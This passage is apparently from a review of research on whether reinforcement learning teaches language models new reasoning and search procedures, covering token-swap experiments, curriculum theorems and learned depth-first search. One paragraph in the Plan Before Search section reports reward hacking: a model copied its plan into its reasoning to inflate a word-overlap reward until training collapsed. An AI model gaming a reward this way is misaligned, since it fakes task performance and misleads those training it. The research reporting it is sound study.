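| The same, and use the base model's own top choice where the two models differ | 14.7 |
| Use the trained model's choice where the two models differ | 18.4 |
| Force "Wait" after certain formulas | 4.5 |

The trained model scored 19.3 per cent. Replacing only about 4 per cent of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. The base model evidently has most of the skills it needs to carry out a solution. In one successful answer, the trained model supplied the word "Wait" just after the base model had added 404 and 405, and the base model then checked for double counting.

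Making a model go back more often isn't enough to improve its accuracy. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but inserting the word by rule cut the base model's accuracy by more than half. Under another rule, which inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The benefit seems to depend on choosing the right moment to pause, which is a matter of search control.

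But in 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, only 2.6 per cent of the replacements were opening or reflective words, while 74.7 per cent changed ordinary wording. Changes of wording may steer an answer towards a better method, or they may do very little. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the reflective replacements and comparing them with a rule that inserts such words equally often. This would show how much of the improvement comes from reflecting at the right moments.

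The 4 per cent figure also makes the change look smaller than it is. The trained model reads all the preceding text before choosing each word, so a single word can reflect the result of a long calculation. The experiment is good evidence that training leads the model to use existing skills at better times or to make better guesses, though it doesn't distinguish between the two. It gives little support to the idea that the model needed a wholly new procedure.

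With 256 attempts, the combined models also solved more problems than the trained model alone, 67.5 per cent against 61.4 per cent. Their lead over the base model was within the range of chance. Training had made the model's answers less varied. Sixteen of its answers had only about three distinct openings between them, compared with nearly 16 for the base model. A trained model may therefore make useful choices that its pass@k doesn't reflect, because it applies them to too narrow a range of answers.

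### Problems the base model never solves

A model gets no useful signal from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems for which a model most needs new ways of reasoning. It proposes overcoming this limit with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged training can also extend the range of problems a model can solve.

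*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training on parts of a problem could have this effect. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only 0.15 per cent. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 35 per cent of the time.

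In practice, the model has gone from never solving the problem to solving it often, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts this as a new ability. In the example, though, the model follows the same ten steps as before, only more accurately. A rise in pass@k can therefore show that training has extended what a model can do without showing that it has changed how the model searches.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that easy problems can determine whether a model learns a procedure at all. In their task with two chains, the model gets a reward of 1 if it stops at the end of the correct chain and 0 otherwise. At each step it can move forward, move backward or jump to the other chain. Their theorem assumes that:

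- the model is a transformer with one layer and a simplified, linear form of attention;
- training changes only the attention weights and follows the exact average gradient;
- the model starts out treating all points alike, can output only points on the chains, and never repeats the previous one;
- it already has a slight preference for moving forward over moving backward, and some tendency to jump.

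If a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end of a chain and the rest start far enough away, the model learns to move forward with a probability as close to 1 as desired, including from starting points it didn't train on. The training time this takes grows with the square of the chain's length. If no training problem starts close to the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

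For example, suppose the model jumps 5 per cent of the time and otherwise moves forward, and that after any jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it starts two steps from the end, it succeeds 95.1 per cent of the time, and cutting jumps to 4 per cent raises this to 96.1 per cent. If it starts 200 steps from the end, it almost always jumps at some point, so the same cut raises its success rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. The reward then gives almost no information about which steps were good.

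The reward has no penalty for length, so a model could also earn a high reward by wandering back and forth along the correct chain until it reached the end. But each extra step is another chance to jump by mistake, so under the theorem's assumptions training favours the direct route.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned language model, on systems of equations in which variables depend on each other. After training only on problems at difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9 per cent of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2 per cent after training on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6 per cent when the mixture stopped at 10. In a simpler version where the variables formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the question and then worked forward through the values.

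These results show that rewarding final answers can strengthen a weak tendency into a reliable procedure that works on harder problems. In the theorem, the model already tended to move forward before training, which supports the view that training builds on existing tendencies. However, following a chain isn't a search, because each point leads to only one next point, so the model has no alternatives to compare.

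### Learning to plan in stages

Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, studied what a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to plan. "Search" in the title means looking up documents, which their models do to answer questions. A question such as where a film's director was born takes two look-ups. The model must write a list of smaller questions, look up each one, summarise what it finds ("refine"), and then answer.

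The reward depends mainly on how many words the answer shares with the correct one. If there is no overlap, the model can still receive a smaller reward for using the required format and for reasoning that matches its plan. Qian and colleagues measure this match by shared words too. In an early version, the model learned to copy its plan into its reasoning to increase this reward, and training collapsed. They prevented this by giving full credit for any overlap between plan and reasoning above 0.25.

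Only a few models learned to plan through reinforcement learning alone. The one shown in detail, Qwen2.5-3B-Base, was trained first to refine and then to plan. When the order was reversed, its performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Without the ability to combine evidence from documents, the model could satisfy the planning reward only superficially.

Other models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct varied its answers too little to find useful plans. Qwen3-4B-Base trained steadily for about 50 steps, but then its output became so random that it no longer followed the required format and so lost the reward.

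Qian and colleagues selected 4,500 example answers from a model that could plan, trained other models to imitate them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across 12 models, accuracy on questions that need several look-ups averaged 5.3 percentage points higher than with a method that taught only refining. In three models, these examples also worked slightly better than examples from a model with 72 billion parameters.

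This is evidence that reinforcement learning can combine simpler skills into a new behaviour. But Qian and colleagues specified the form of the plan and rewarded the model for following it, so the result doesn't show that rewarding only correct answers would produce planning. The model also writes one plan and carries it out, and they don't show it comparing plans or predicting which would work better.

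### Depth-first search from a single reward

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem about an agent searching a tree that it can't see. The agent starts at the top, and at each point it can go down one of k branches or back up. At the end of a branch, it learns whether it has found the goal. It gets a single reward for reaching the goal, and the episode ends if it makes an impossible move or repeats a move at the same point.

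The agent is a small transformer with two attention heads. One head can identify which branches the agent has already tried at the current point, and the other can detect when the agent has reached a dead end. The trainable weights all start at zero, so the agent initially chooses at random. Yang and colleagues train it with an exact policy gradient, first on trees one level deep and then on trees with two levels. During the second stage, they freeze all the weights except those that lower the scores of branches the agent has already tried.

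If the goal is equally likely to lie down any branch and some further technical conditions hold, the agent provably learns depth-first search, going back from each dead end to the most recent point with an untried branch. After training on trees of at most two levels, it finds the goal with a probability as close to 1 as desired in trees up to any chosen maximum depth. The bound on training time grows exponentially with that maximum depth, even though the training trees never get deeper.

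The agent needs the second stage because it never has to give up on a whole branch in trees with one level. Suppose a point below the top has three branches, each with a score of 2, and going up has a score of −6. The first head subtracts a/m from the score of each branch already tried, where m is the number tried and a is a learned weight. With a = 12, the agent rarely repeats a branch while another is left. But once it has tried all three, each has a score of −2, so it goes up only 0.6 per cent of the time and usually ends the episode by repeating a branch. With a = 40, it instead goes up 98.6 per cent of the time.

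Taufeeque and colleagues extended the reach of a search in the Sokoban network by increasing some weights by hand. Here, policy gradient training produces a similar change. Because the agent starts with no preferences, this is the clearest case of reward producing a new search procedure.

The design of the task helps a lot. Once the agent has gone up from a point, it can't return, because going back down would repeat a move. Any strategy that always finds the goal must therefore finish each branch before leaving it, which is depth-first search. The researchers also chose an architecture with a suitable place for each part of the procedure. In most mathematics problems, by contrast, a model can earn the same reward by guessing well, and nobody has set aside parts of the network for remembering failed attempts.

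Yang and colleagues also consider trees in which the goal is more likely to be down some branches than others. Suppose there are two branches, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent tries the more likely branch first, it needs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 moves on average, because a wrong choice means going down, up and down again. If it tries the other branch first, it needs 2.6. The agent always finds the goal in either order, so without discounting it earns the same reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns an average of 0.96 with the better order and 0.85 with the worse one.

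Discounting therefore gives the agent a reason to improve its search control. Yang and colleagues prove that trying the most likely branches first is the best strategy when the discount is slight enough. Their agents learned to do this in simulations, but the proof that training succeeds covers only the case where all branches are equally likely.
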